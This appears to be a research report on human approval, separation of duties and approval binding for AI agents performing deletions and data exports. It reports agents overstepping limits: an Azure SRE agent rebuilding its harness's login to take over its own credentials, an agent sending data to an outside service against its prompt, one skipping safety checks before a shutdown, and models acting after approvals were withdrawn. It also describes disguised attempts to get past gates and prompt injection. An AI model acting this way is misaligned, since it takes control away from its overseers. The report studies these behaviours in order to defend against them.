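Article 14(5) includes the word "separately", so it requires two separate checks of the evidence. NIST's wording on dual authorization does not require this, and two people could satisfy it by approving a deletion together, with the second trusting the first. Lawmakers reserved the requirement for separate checks for a case in which a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and they did not extend it to deletions or account closures.

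### Exports

Data export law mostly regulates where the data goes, who receives it and what it contains, with few rules on who starts the export. Under Chapter V of the GDPR, a company may send personal data outside the European Economic Area if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if the company uses safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Narrow exceptions cover cases such as explicit consent. A company that uses the standard clauses must also assess whether the recipient country's laws would undermine them.

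A lawyer can do most of this work once for each recipient, before any agent runs. A program can then check each export by comparing the recipient and the type of data with a list of approved transfers. Chapter V does not require a person to approve each file, and a person's approval would not make a transfer to another country lawful if it had no legal basis.

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data sets quantity thresholds. Since April 2025 it has prohibited or restricted certain commercial deals that give countries of concern, such as China and Russia, or people and companies tied to them, access to Americans' data. It generally prohibits selling the data to any of them, but allows companies to hire them as suppliers with access to it under set security requirements. Since October 2025, companies with restricted deals have also needed a compliance programme and yearly audits,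 and they must keep records for ten years. The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or names are removed.

For health data, the rule applies once dealings with the same recipient cover more than 10,000 people in total over twelve months. An agent that sends a supplier the records of 50 new patients a day would exceed that threshold on day 201, though that day's file would be no larger than the first. An approver who sees only that day's request cannot detect this, so the system has to keep a running total for each recipient and show it alongside the request.

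HIPAA, the US health privacy law, comes closer to requiring a check on each disclosure. It binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and lets them share patient records for treatment, payment and routine operations without the patient's written permission. Most disclosures for purposes other than treatment must be limited to the minimum necessary. A standard procedure is enough for the routine ones, but for the rest the organisation must set criteria and review each request individually. HIPAA does not state that the reviewer must be human or must be someone other than the sender, so an organisation that wants either condition has to add it. HIPAA also requires organisations to record activity involving electronic patient data and to evaluate security periodically.

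### Guidance written for agents

Explicit recommendations for human approval of irreversible actions appear in voluntary guidance. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval at checkpoints such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also advises companies to enforce the approval in the system itself instead of in the prompt, and to deny an action by default when the approver is unreachable. Singapore launched the first version in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the current text dates from May, with an update in June.

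IMDA gives the example of Dayos, which uses an agent for internal IT requests. The agent handles about 60% of them alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, but an engineer must sign off. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments. Barring an agent from an action is stricter than any approval rule, and may also be cheaper for rare actions.

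The framework does not require the approver to be a different person from the one who gave the agent its task. In its example from Tencent, the engineer who uses a coding agent also approves its commands. This divides duties between the human and the agent, but a mistaken instruction from the engineer would pass approval because the same engineer reviews the resulting command.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, makes the same distinction in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which recommends some approval tools for cases where the user is also the approver and others for cases where reviewers have a separate role. AWS calls for stricter approval of data deletions and external communications than of low-risk changes, but lets each company decide whether that means one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel. AWS also warns against letting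 a language model alone decide which actions are risky, because a prompt injection could make the model rate a dangerous action as safe.

A second AWS practice, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, lets medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is notified, whereas the first requires a reviewer even for low-risk changes. Both require approval for high-risk actions, and the second explicitly includes irreversible ones. A company that follows AWS's advice still has to decide for itself how much oversight ordinary edits need.

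Both the Singapore framework and AWS favour blocking an action when no approver answers. This is sensible for most deletions, but for an erasure request it prolongs the company's failure to comply. AWS also recommends escalating to a second reviewer, which suits erasure requests better.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes software security standards, including the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that AISVS requires a program or policy engine outside the model to make access decisions about an agent's actions. A working text of the standard also required explicit human approval for privileged or irreversible actions, including destructive deletes and notifications to outsiders.

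Microsoft's guidance is the most explicit about separating one agent from another. According to Jing, Microsoft's cloud adoption guidance recommends using several agents where a process crosses a compliance boundary, such as one to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. This follows the form of separation of duties, but it would not satisfy the Platform Work Directive, which requires a human, or NIST's dual authorization, which requires two humans.

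### Uneven support for the two controls

The table compares the main texts. "Testing" includes audits and evaluations, which may not involve running the agent at all.

| Text | Human decision beforehand | Two approvers | Testing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only for some automated decisions, with exceptions | No | Regular tests of security measures | Records of data processing |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for workers' contracts and accounts | No | Evaluation at least every two years | Written reasons |
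| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the system goes on the market | Automatic logs |
| US bulk data rule | No | No | Yearly audit of restricted dealings | Ten years |
| HIPAA | Individual review of non-routine disclosures, not necessarily by a person | No | Periodic evaluation | Activity logs |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Separate duties in the moderate and high baselines | Optional | Yes | Yes |
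| IMDA | Yes, for irreversible actions | No | Repeated runs before and after launch | Logs that nobody can delete |
| AWS, approval practices | Yes, for high-risk actions | Optional | Not covered | Reviewer, time and decision |

Explicit standards cover separation of duties, and NIST's catalogue gives it a numbered control. None of the provisions above mentions replay testing, so the case for it rests on general duties to test and on engineering practice.

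Some of those general duties fit replay testing well. NIST's control CM-4(1), part of the high baseline, requires an organisation to analyse changes to a system in a separate test environment before putting them into operation. Replacing an agent's model is such a change, and the organisation could analyse it by rerunning last month's deletion requests against a copy of the database. The GDPR's duty to test security measures could also cover a rerun that checks whether the agent still stops for approval.

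In its framework, IMDA comes closest to describing replay testing. It recommends running the same inputs several times, in an environment that resembles the live one, to check that the results are stable, and testing whether the agent seeks human approval when it should. It also lists model updates among the changes that should trigger a review, and advises companies to use what they learn from monitoring to improve their tests. A company that followed all of this could build a replay test from its own logs, but the framework doesn't include a recommendation to keep recorded cases for that purpose, or specify how many cases to run or what failure rate would count as a pass.

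Data protection law also limits what a company may keep for replay. A trace, the record of an agent's run, can contain everything the agent read, including customers' names and messages. Under the GDPR, a company may not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and a customer's erasure request can extend to the traces that mention them. A company can replace the personal details with invented ones before storing a trace, but the agent will then face a slightly different case in the replay. For example, a deletion that happened because two names were similar may not recur.

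## How is separation of duties built into an agent system, and what does it cost?

Standards such as NIST's catalogue leave each organisation to implement separation of duties in software. In the system that Jing built and tested, a planner, the only part that has to be an AI model, proposes an action. A policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor performs it, and an auditor later checks the log.

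### One deletion through four roles

Suppose a company uses these four roles for its customer database, and the agent that removes duplicates concludes that customer 4817 is the same person as customer 4790.

The *planner* is the agent itself. Its credential only lets it read customer records and file requests. It files a request to delete customer 4817, giving the matching name and address as the reason. The log records the request, the time, the agent's identity and its task. The agent can then continue with the rest of the list.

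The *policy gate* is an ordinary program that compares the request with written rules. In Jing's system it returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny, or ask, which refers the request to a person. The gate has no credential that can delete anything, but it needs read access to the customer database to check the agent's reason, which may be wrong. For example, a rule could refer every deletion of a paying customer to a person, which would cover customer 4817, who pays every month. The gate logs its verdict and the rule that produced it.

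If that person doesn't answer in time, Jing's system denies the request and logs the denial without attributing it to anyone, because no one made the decision. AWS warns that without a time limit, the agent can stall indefinitely while reviewers are unavailable. Erasure requests have legal deadlines, so they should be escalated instead of expiring.

The *executor* holds the only credential that can delete a customer. It checks that the approval is unused and covers this exact request, then sends the deletion and logs the result. If the database doesn't confirm the deletion, the executor should log the outcome as unknown and check whether the customer still exists before trying again.

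The *auditor* can read the log but cannot edit it or run anything. It checks on a schedule for mismatches, such as an approval with no result or a missing customer with no approval. These checks come too late to save customer 4817, but they can reveal that an agent has found a way around the gate. An audit finding that nobody answers should stay open, because letting it expire would hide the problem.

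This arrangement works only if the executor's credential is the only one, because a stray token like the one at PocketOS would bypass the gate.

### Typed requests and command strings

A typed request has separate fields for the operation, the target and the arguments, and each field accepts only certain values. The gate can then apply short rules. A tutorial from Microsoft for its agent governance toolkit has one rule that sends every account closure to a branch manager and another that refuses every deletion. Both rules depend only on the operation's type. By default, the tutorial's setup allows any operation the rules don't mention, which is a poor choice for irreversible actions because a newly added operation would run unchecked.

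A command string is a line of text for a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Many lines can have the same effect, so the gate has to work out what a line will do before it can apply a rule. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "fragile" and says that a rule on command text isn't a security boundary. It recommends a sandbox for protection that doesn't depend on how a command is worded.

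A tool's design determines how much of an action the gate can check directly. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a policy engine built at Google, contrasts a tool for sending money with a tool for running Python code. The first takes a recipient and an amount as arguments, which a rule can check directly. The second takes a whole program as a single argument, so judging it requires analyzing the program.

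Typed values also let a gate limit one step based on the results of an earlier one. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. Sapien can require the agent to read the transaction history first, then permit a payment only to a sender in that history and only for the amount received. A fixed list of allowed tools could only permit payments of any size to anyone or block all payments.

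A clear, well-formed request can still be a mistake, such as "Delete customer 4817" when 4817 is the wrong customer. Sapien is not designed to catch this kind of error. If a user asks to delete the wrong file, the engine permits the deletion because it is within the task. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate confirmation step after their engine for high-stakes actions.

### Keeping the gate, its rules and the log out of reach

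An agent can approve its own requests if it can edit the gate's rules, and remove the evidence if it can edit the log. It doesn't have to be malicious to get around its controls. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes an early test of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. At the time, the agent's code ran on the same machine as the harness, the program that enforced policy and fetched credentials. When the agent's access token for a code-hosting service expired, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure from it, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use, taking over the harness's job of controlling its access.

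Jing keeps the gate, the rules and the log where the agent cannot write. Digital fingerprints of the gate and the rules, also stored there, would reveal a later change to either.

The agent can also influence the rules indirectly when a model writes them. Sapien has a model write a fresh policy for each task, but that model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email that the agent reads later cannot affect the policy. *Trident* (2026) similarly withholds the planner's requests from its policy-writing model, because untrusted text may have shaped them. The drawback is that the user may have to review legitimate needs that arise partway through a task.

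A second model that judges each action at the gate needs clear rules, as the agent does. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the permission checkers of three widely used coding agents, which approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. For 132 of the 143 such actions, neither the user's request nor any tool output had stated the limit. One user, for example, asked for the deletion of old experiment files without saying whose files the agent could remove. Adding the missing rules cut the share of those 132 actions that the checkers wrongly approved from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

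### What Jing measured

Jing's system is small, with 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules. The 313 test cases fall into five groups:

- 54 normal tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 disguised attempts to get a dangerous operation past the gate
- 31 attempts to misuse an approval
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file

Jing ran the cases on eight variants of the system, from direct execution with no gate to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of 117 disguised attempts that a variant permitted. It excludes five other attempts that could not have run anyway.

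| Variant | Attempts permitted, of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that reads command text | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full four-role design | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with a file check before execution | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, inside the sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

A variant that accepted only typed requests permitted 22.2%, but it could receive just 18 of the attempts, so this figure isn't comparable with the others.

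The sandbox accounts for 27 of the 106 attempts that the finished system stopped and direct execution permitted. That is about a quarter of the improvement and three quarters of what the rest of the design had missed. The split depends partly on the order of the steps, because Jing added the sandbox last and so credited it only with attempts that had already passed the gate. In a separate experiment, Jing ran attempts with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the attempt ran with the sandbox off but failed with it on. A company that copied the four roles without the sandbox should expect protection closer to the 30.8% figure.

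The 7.7% is partly a prediction. Jing simulated the sandbox for the full set of cases, then ran 94 of the attempts for real. Of the 66 that tested the sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is misleading because the simulation had predicted 3.0% for those 66. It had also predicted that five of the full 94 would succeed, and none of those was among the five that did. One real attempt deleted a decoy file outside the agent's workspace without triggering any refusal. The simulation relied on the false assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a place also blocks deleting from it.

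In the first test run with the sandbox off, two attempts reached the live installation instead of the test copy and deleted a protected file. A check that ran after each case detected the deletion. Jing restored the file exactly, excluded the attempts that could reach the live system, and repeated the run. Anyone testing destructive actions should use a machine with no connection to the live one.

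Jing tested whether a prompt could replace the gate by telling three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models were Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and each judged 150 of the cases five times. They permitted the dangerous operation in 349 of 447 readable decisions (78.1%), and permitted 94.7% of the disguised attempts. One model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, even with randomness set to the minimum.

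These results would look better with a person present to answer requests for approval. Jing's headline figures count each request as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request, even though the prompt told the models to ask. When the gate is counted the same way, the deployed system still allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations. That is the fairer figure to compare with the models' 78.1%, but the models judged a sample of 150 cases and the gate judged all 313, so the comparison indicates the direction of the difference but not its size.

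The deployed system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. All six refusals came from the sandbox and none from the gate, mainly because the gate's rules allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not. Giving the two the same boundaries should remove most of these refusals.

Ordinary testing missed a defect in the log. The log was complete when one process wrote at a time, but it lost 9.66% of its records when two wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. An auditor working from such a log could miss an unauthorised deletion or report an authorised one as unauthorised. Jing fixed the defect with a lock that admits one writer at a time, which cut the loss to zero but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

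Jing found three other defects by running the tests, and none of the four by reviewing the design. Two involved approvals that an agent could misuse. The third crashed two branches of the gate, which made the system look stricter because it treated a crash as a refusal.

Jing worked alone and wrote both the gate and the attempts to defeat it, so an outside attacker might do better. Jing also used only one Windows computer and did not test agents that collude.

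### L3M: proofs about permissions

Tests can find holes in a permission system but cannot show that none remain. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon for running agents, with proofs that some of its checks are correct. The system is written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can also verify mathematical proofs. Each agent receives tokens for what it may do, such as editing one folder or contacting certain hosts. A tool cannot act without the matching token, and the model never sees tools for which the agent has no token.

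The proofs establish, for example, that no agent can grant itself permissions and that a new agent never starts with more authority than the agent that created it. This precision is useful because a simpler claim, that every agent's permissions lie within those stored for the first agent in its family tree, turned out to be false one level down, and Eisenach and colleagues had to prove a corrected version. But each proof covers a single check, not a whole session, and the results depend on the compiler, the operating system and other trusted programs. A proof that a deletion is within an agent's permissions also does not show that the agent chose the right customer.

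L3M selects actions for review based on whether the system can undo them. It saves a file's old contents before an edit, so edits run without review. Under the default setting, a call to a tool whose effects cannot be undone goes to review unless a token already limits what the tool can reach. A database command that deletes customer 4817 would therefore need review, but sending that customer's medical records to an approved code repository would not, even though nobody can undo the disclosure. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an approved destination does not make every disclosure acceptable. A company exporting regulated data would have to use the stricter setting, which sends every call to review.

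Separation of duties in L3M also covers a pair of powers that matters for exports, reading private data and sending data out. In one arrangement, an agent with private files has no network access, and a second agent with network access has no private files. The first can only mail questions to the second. If each run allows one transcript of messages, padded to a fixed length of *k* bytes, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8*k* bits,

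where S is the private data, E is everything the second agent sends out, Z is the information already public, and I measures how much E reveals about S. The bound fails if the agents have any other channel, including the timing of their messages. It also limits the amount of data and not its sensitivity. A 100-byte message is long enough to name a patient and a diagnosis.

For an action that needs review, L3M replaces the usual permission prompt with a short exchange between two models. A reviewer model reads the request and the agent's reason, then judges the action safe or unsafe, sometimes suggesting a safer alternative. The agent can proceed if the verdict is safe, defend the request if the verdict is unsafe, switch to the alternative, or withdraw. A person decides only if the two models still disagree, and in an unattended session the default is to reject. This saves human time, but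 it lets two models approve an irreversible action without a person, so it matters whether they make the same mistakes.

Eisenach and colleagues measured the time and computation that review added on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5 was the agent, and a smaller Claude model reviewed only its shell commands. Each review took a median of 8.6 seconds and about 2.6 extra model calls. Reviewing raised the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by about 50%. Success rates barely changed. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of reviewed calls, so a person would have had to decide about 6 of every 1,000 tool calls overall.

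The low number doesn't establish that the reviews were good. The reviewer initially objected to about a third of the commands, but dropped about nine in ten of those objections after hearing the agent's defence. The measurements don't show whether the reviewer was too cautious at first or the agent talked it out of sound objections.

Removing the shell altogether, so that nothing needed review, reduced the number of tasks solved by more. The agent solved 27.0% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 41.7% with an unreviewed shell.

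### Azure SRE Agent: fewer approvals

Mehta and Agarwal want people to approve fewer actions. They argue that if every meaningful step needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". They propose making harmful actions impossible in the agent's environment, so that a person has fewer actions to judge.

Microsoft moved the agent's code into its own small virtual machine, with the harness outside it. The machine's outgoing connections are blocked unless the harness permits them. In an earlier incident, the agent had to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The prompt prohibited this, but nothing in the network blocked it. Blocking connections by default prevents such an export without involving an approver.

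The agent's programs also no longer hold real credentials. They receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the virtual machine swaps it for a real credential after checking the destination and the operation. The proxy performs part of the executor's role, since the agent can use a credential for one approved request but cannot copy or save it.

Neither measure would have prevented another of the incidents, because the agent had valid access and used it wrongly. It had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. After the third check, the logging service failed. The agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and shut the machine down without finishing the checks.

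For now, the agent can read freely, but changes need human approval and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* likewise makes read-only access the default and offers a higher permission level that lets the agent carry out approved actions directly. Microsoft is also building a separate guard to score each action by its operation, its target and the evidence for it, and to let low-risk actions run without human approval. A proposal to delete customer 4817 would combine a dangerous operation, a paying customer and weak evidence, so the guard should hold it for review. Mehta and Agarwal call this guard the least settled part of their design.

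Unlike the work of Jing and of Eisenach and colleagues, their article draws on a year in production, but it gives no error or refusal rates. It does report gaps in the new design. One let the agent perform a blocked action through a different channel that skipped the check. Microsoft has since closed this gap, which resembles the one at PocketOS.

### Delay and refused work

A gate that applies fixed rules adds very little time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a company's written policy into rules that take microseconds to check. When a model checked each state-changing action instead, runs took 74% longer. Model checks also cost money, whereas the gate uses no model. Jing's three models averaged $0.22 per decision, so checking an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would cost $220 a day.

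Writing the rules can take much longer than applying them. Sapien's fixed checks take under a millisecond, plus 15 to 45 milliseconds to intercept and log the call. But writing new rules took 148 seconds per task on long office and programming tasks. The average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. A company with a fixed process, such as removing duplicate customer records, can write its rules once and avoid this delay on each task.

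The log can become a bottleneck too. In Jing's first version, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds once the log had 50,000 lines, a size that a few hundred decisions a day would produce in a month or two. Searching backwards from the newest record cut the time to under a millisecond.

Wrongly refusing an action can end a task. On the long tasks, agents recovered from 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On a set of 97 shorter tasks, they recovered from only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked actions that change something, such as sending an email or editing a payment, and the agent had no alternative. False refusals therefore do the most damage on these actions, which are also the ones that most need a gate. They were rare, however, and Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than an agent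 with no policy, depending on the model.

Faulty rules cause some of these refusals. When a model turned an airline's policy into 79 candidate rules, only 10 passed Yu and colleagues' checks. One faulty rule required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything, which blocked the tools it needed to look the customer up. Some faults appear only in use, so they also ran their finished rules on recordings of an agent that had worked without a gate. During development, this test exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs. A company can run the same test on its own records before switching on a gate.

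A good gate can also improve an agent's work. In the airline tests, Yu and colleagues cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent became more likely to succeed at a task several times in a row. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple fixed checks raised task success. Both studies scored the final state of the records, so one forbidden change could spoil an otherwise correct result.

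## How is an approval kept tied to the exact action that was approved?

The executor may act milliseconds or days after the approver answers, and other people and programs can change the data in the meantime. Suppose a staff member approves deleting customer record 4817 as a duplicate of 4790. Before the executor runs the deletion, a colleague notices the same duplicate and deletes 4790. The approved request has not changed, but running it would now remove the customer's last record.

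Circumstances can change between an approval and the action, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The target can change, for example when a folder's name is redirected to a different folder. Someone can rewrite a file that the approved command will run. The approver can also withdraw consent, or the company can tighten its policy, while the request is queued.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval given to an agent should hold for only one complete action, which is called approval binding. They describe a similar protection for bank customers in European payment rules from 2018, which link the code a customer enters for a remote payment to the amount and payee on the screen. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

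### Approvals that never fitted and approvals that went stale

Comparing an approval with the request can reveal an action that the approval never covered. An approval that did cover the action can still go stale after the approver agrees, and detecting that also requires rechecking the facts the approval was based on.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and its fix) for Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. In 12 of them, the product executed something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. One OpenClaw approval prompt omitted some of the command's arguments, so the user approved less than what ran. Another flaw let a user's approval for a command in one directory apply in a different directory. Corgea's *OpenClaw Node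 system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* describes a third, in which an approved request could run again with different environment settings. Those settings can change what a command does.

In the other five advisories, something changed after the approval, but the approval remained valid. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes how a caller could get approval to run a script in OpenClaw, rewrite the script, and run the new contents under the old approval. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026), OpenClaw also delivered queued actions without checking them against the current policy, so an action could go through after the rule that had allowed it was no longer in force. In Cursor, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), once a user had accepted a server entry in a shared configuration file, someone else could replace the command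 behind it without triggering a new prompt.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the split between 12 and five is weak evidence of how common each failure is in other products. But a check for changes since the approval would have missed most of these flaws.

### Building the binding

A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing one character of the data gives a different digest. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built puts each request into a standard form and then computes a digest of the whole request. The standard form ensures that the same arguments in another order give the same digest. The approver's phone signs the digest. The gateway stores the request and runs that stored copy after approval. If the agent resubmits the request with different arguments, the gateway rejects it.

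A digest of the command alone would not have shown that OpenClaw's script had been rewritten, so any file the command runs needs a digest too. Jing's four-role system blocked 61.3% of post-approval changes without recomputing the file's digest just before execution, and 90.3% with that step.

The approver also has to see what the digest covers. The gateway writes the approval card from the stored request and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Kodathala and colleagues showed 23 attacks to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The experiment didn't test how often human approvers would notice the same details.

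A *named target and operation* protect against changes that a digest doesn't detect. For example, the digest of the request "send to the research partner" stays the same when somebody edits the partner's entry in the address book. The approval should therefore identify the target by something that nobody reassigns, such as an account number, and include the target's version number if it has one. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies this to agents that make purchases in a web browser. Its software records the recipient and amount at approval, then compares them with the outgoing request when it is sent. If a web page swaps the recipient after the user's click, the comparison fails.

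An *expiry time* limits how long a stale approval can do harm. It does not detect changes, so if the colleague deletes customer 4790 two minutes after the approval, an approval with a ten-minute expiry stays valid for another eight minutes.

A *single-use* approval authorizes one action, once. Security engineers call the reuse of an old approval a replay, which is unrelated to replay testing. Jing's system blocked 77.8% of reuse attempts before approvals were made single-use and 100% afterward. Single-use approvals also help prevent double payments when a confirmation is lost, because the agent needs a new approval to retry, which gives someone a chance to check whether the first attempt worked.

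The record of used approvals must be stored where restoring the agent's saved state cannot reset it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software on which developers build and run agents. In five, restoring an earlier state of the run made a used approval valid again, and the action ran twice. The audit also tested whether eight approval mechanisms tied the executed action to the approved one. Three did, one did partly, and in the other four another party or program could change the action after it was approved. These are default behaviours, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

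The last remedy is a *final check in the same atomic step as the effect*. Rechecking just before acting narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because something can still change after the recheck. An atomic step happens completely or not at all, and nothing can intervene partway. A database can do this with a conditional command, such as one that deletes customer 4817 only if the record is still at version 12, customer 4790 still exists and approval 88 is unused.

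Leaving the recheck to the agent works less well. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested a program that rewrites the user's request to instruct the agent to act in one step or confirm the current state immediately before acting. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this program and two other measures together cut the rate of check-to-use flaws only from 12% to 8% in a benchmark of 66 tasks.

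Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured how much each part of a binding contributes. Shu used a separate program to change the circumstances of 10,302 recorded proposals after the initial check, which made 4,403 of the proposals invalid.

| What the system checked | Invalid actions that ran |
|---|---|
| Only the initial approval | 100% |
| That the action was unchanged | 60.5% |
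| That permissions and policy were unchanged | 39.0% |
| Both together, at the moment of execution | 0% |

Each of the four versions allowed all 5,899 actions that were still valid. The zero is partly due to the set-up, because the program changed only facts that the full binding covers.

### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro combines these checks into one rule, called commit-time authorization. To commit an action is to make its effect durable, for example when the database actually removes the record. At that moment, the service that carries out the action must hold at least one complete and current justification for it. A justification has five parts, shown here for customer 4817:

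- **Grant.** A live approval that names the whole action, in this case the staff member's approval of the deletion.
- **Premises.** The facts the approval depends on, such as customer 4790 still existing.
- **Dependencies.** Steps that must finish first, such as a snapshot of the record.
- **Binding.** A match between the approved action and the request about to run, covering its operation, target and digest.
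- **Eligibility.** Permission to use this route, which the agent loses if someone cancels its run.

A policy must always require a grant and a binding, while the other parts depend on the kind of action. Let *c* be the exact action and *J* a justification with grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, binding *b* and eligibility *e*. Then

Valid(*J*, *c*) ≡ Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*),

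and the service may commit *c* only if

∃ *J* ∈ 𝒞 : Valid(*J*, *c*),

where 𝒞 is the set of justifications on offer. Shape requires every part that the policy demands to be present exactly once. Trusted requires each claim to come from a source with authority over it, so the agent cannot vouch for its own approval. Coherent requires all the claims to name the same justification. In plain words, at least one justification must pass every test by itself, on the facts as they stand at the moment of the effect. If two managers approved the same deletion and one withdraws, the other's approval is still enough.

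Santos-Grueiro gives a case where the outcome depends on coherence. A manager gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. A manager gives approval 4 for the change at version 8 and later withdraws that approval, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Is the approval live? | Ticket version it was given for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7, out of date |
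| Approval 4 | No, withdrawn | 8, current |
| The two combined | Yes, from approval 3 | 8, from approval 4 |

A program that checks separately for a live approval and for a claim with the current version number, 8, finds both, and both are authentic. But the live approval is not for version 8, so the program makes a change that no live approval covers. Commit-time authorization blocks the change because the two claims belong to different justifications. None of the 17 advisories involves this fault, and Santos-Grueiro shows it only in constructed cases.

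A single atomic step is hard to arrange when the approvals and the data sit in different services, because neither service can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro uses a *reservation*, a short-lived permit that the approval service issues for one exact action. The database marks the reservation as used in the same transaction as the change. However, withdrawing the approval may not cancel a reservation already issued. If a reservation lasts a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the action can still happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, this limit is 1.002 seconds.

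A very short reservation also causes failures. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no approved change finished within 100 milliseconds, because the client was too slow. When each worker had its own process and its own target, at least 99.69% finished within 300 milliseconds. When 16 changes to the same record all depended on its current version, exactly one succeeded, because it created a new version that made the other 15 out of date. A company that approves changes to one record in batches would often run into this conflict.

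Santos-Grueiro used the proof-checking language Lean to verify a mathematical model of the scheme. In the model, the selection step always picks one whole justification, and a reservation works only once and only for its own action. Every action has a valid justification when it commits, provided that all actions pass through the service and that the check and the effect happen in one step. Ruling out the ticket case also requires that the services issue accurate claims and never reuse a justification's identifier. The proofs do not cover crashes or show that the Python programs match the model.

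### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would notice by themselves when an approval no longer held, using 18 tasks. The prompt told each model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the model completed the task through an unauthorised change.

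| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's cybersecurity filter blocked the other runs. Models could not have discovered some of the silent changes, but the ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those 14, and Gemma in 13. A status tool helped only a model that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

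Notices worked much better, but they have to arrive before the model acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. Even if a model obeys every notice, its approval can become invalid just after it last checks.

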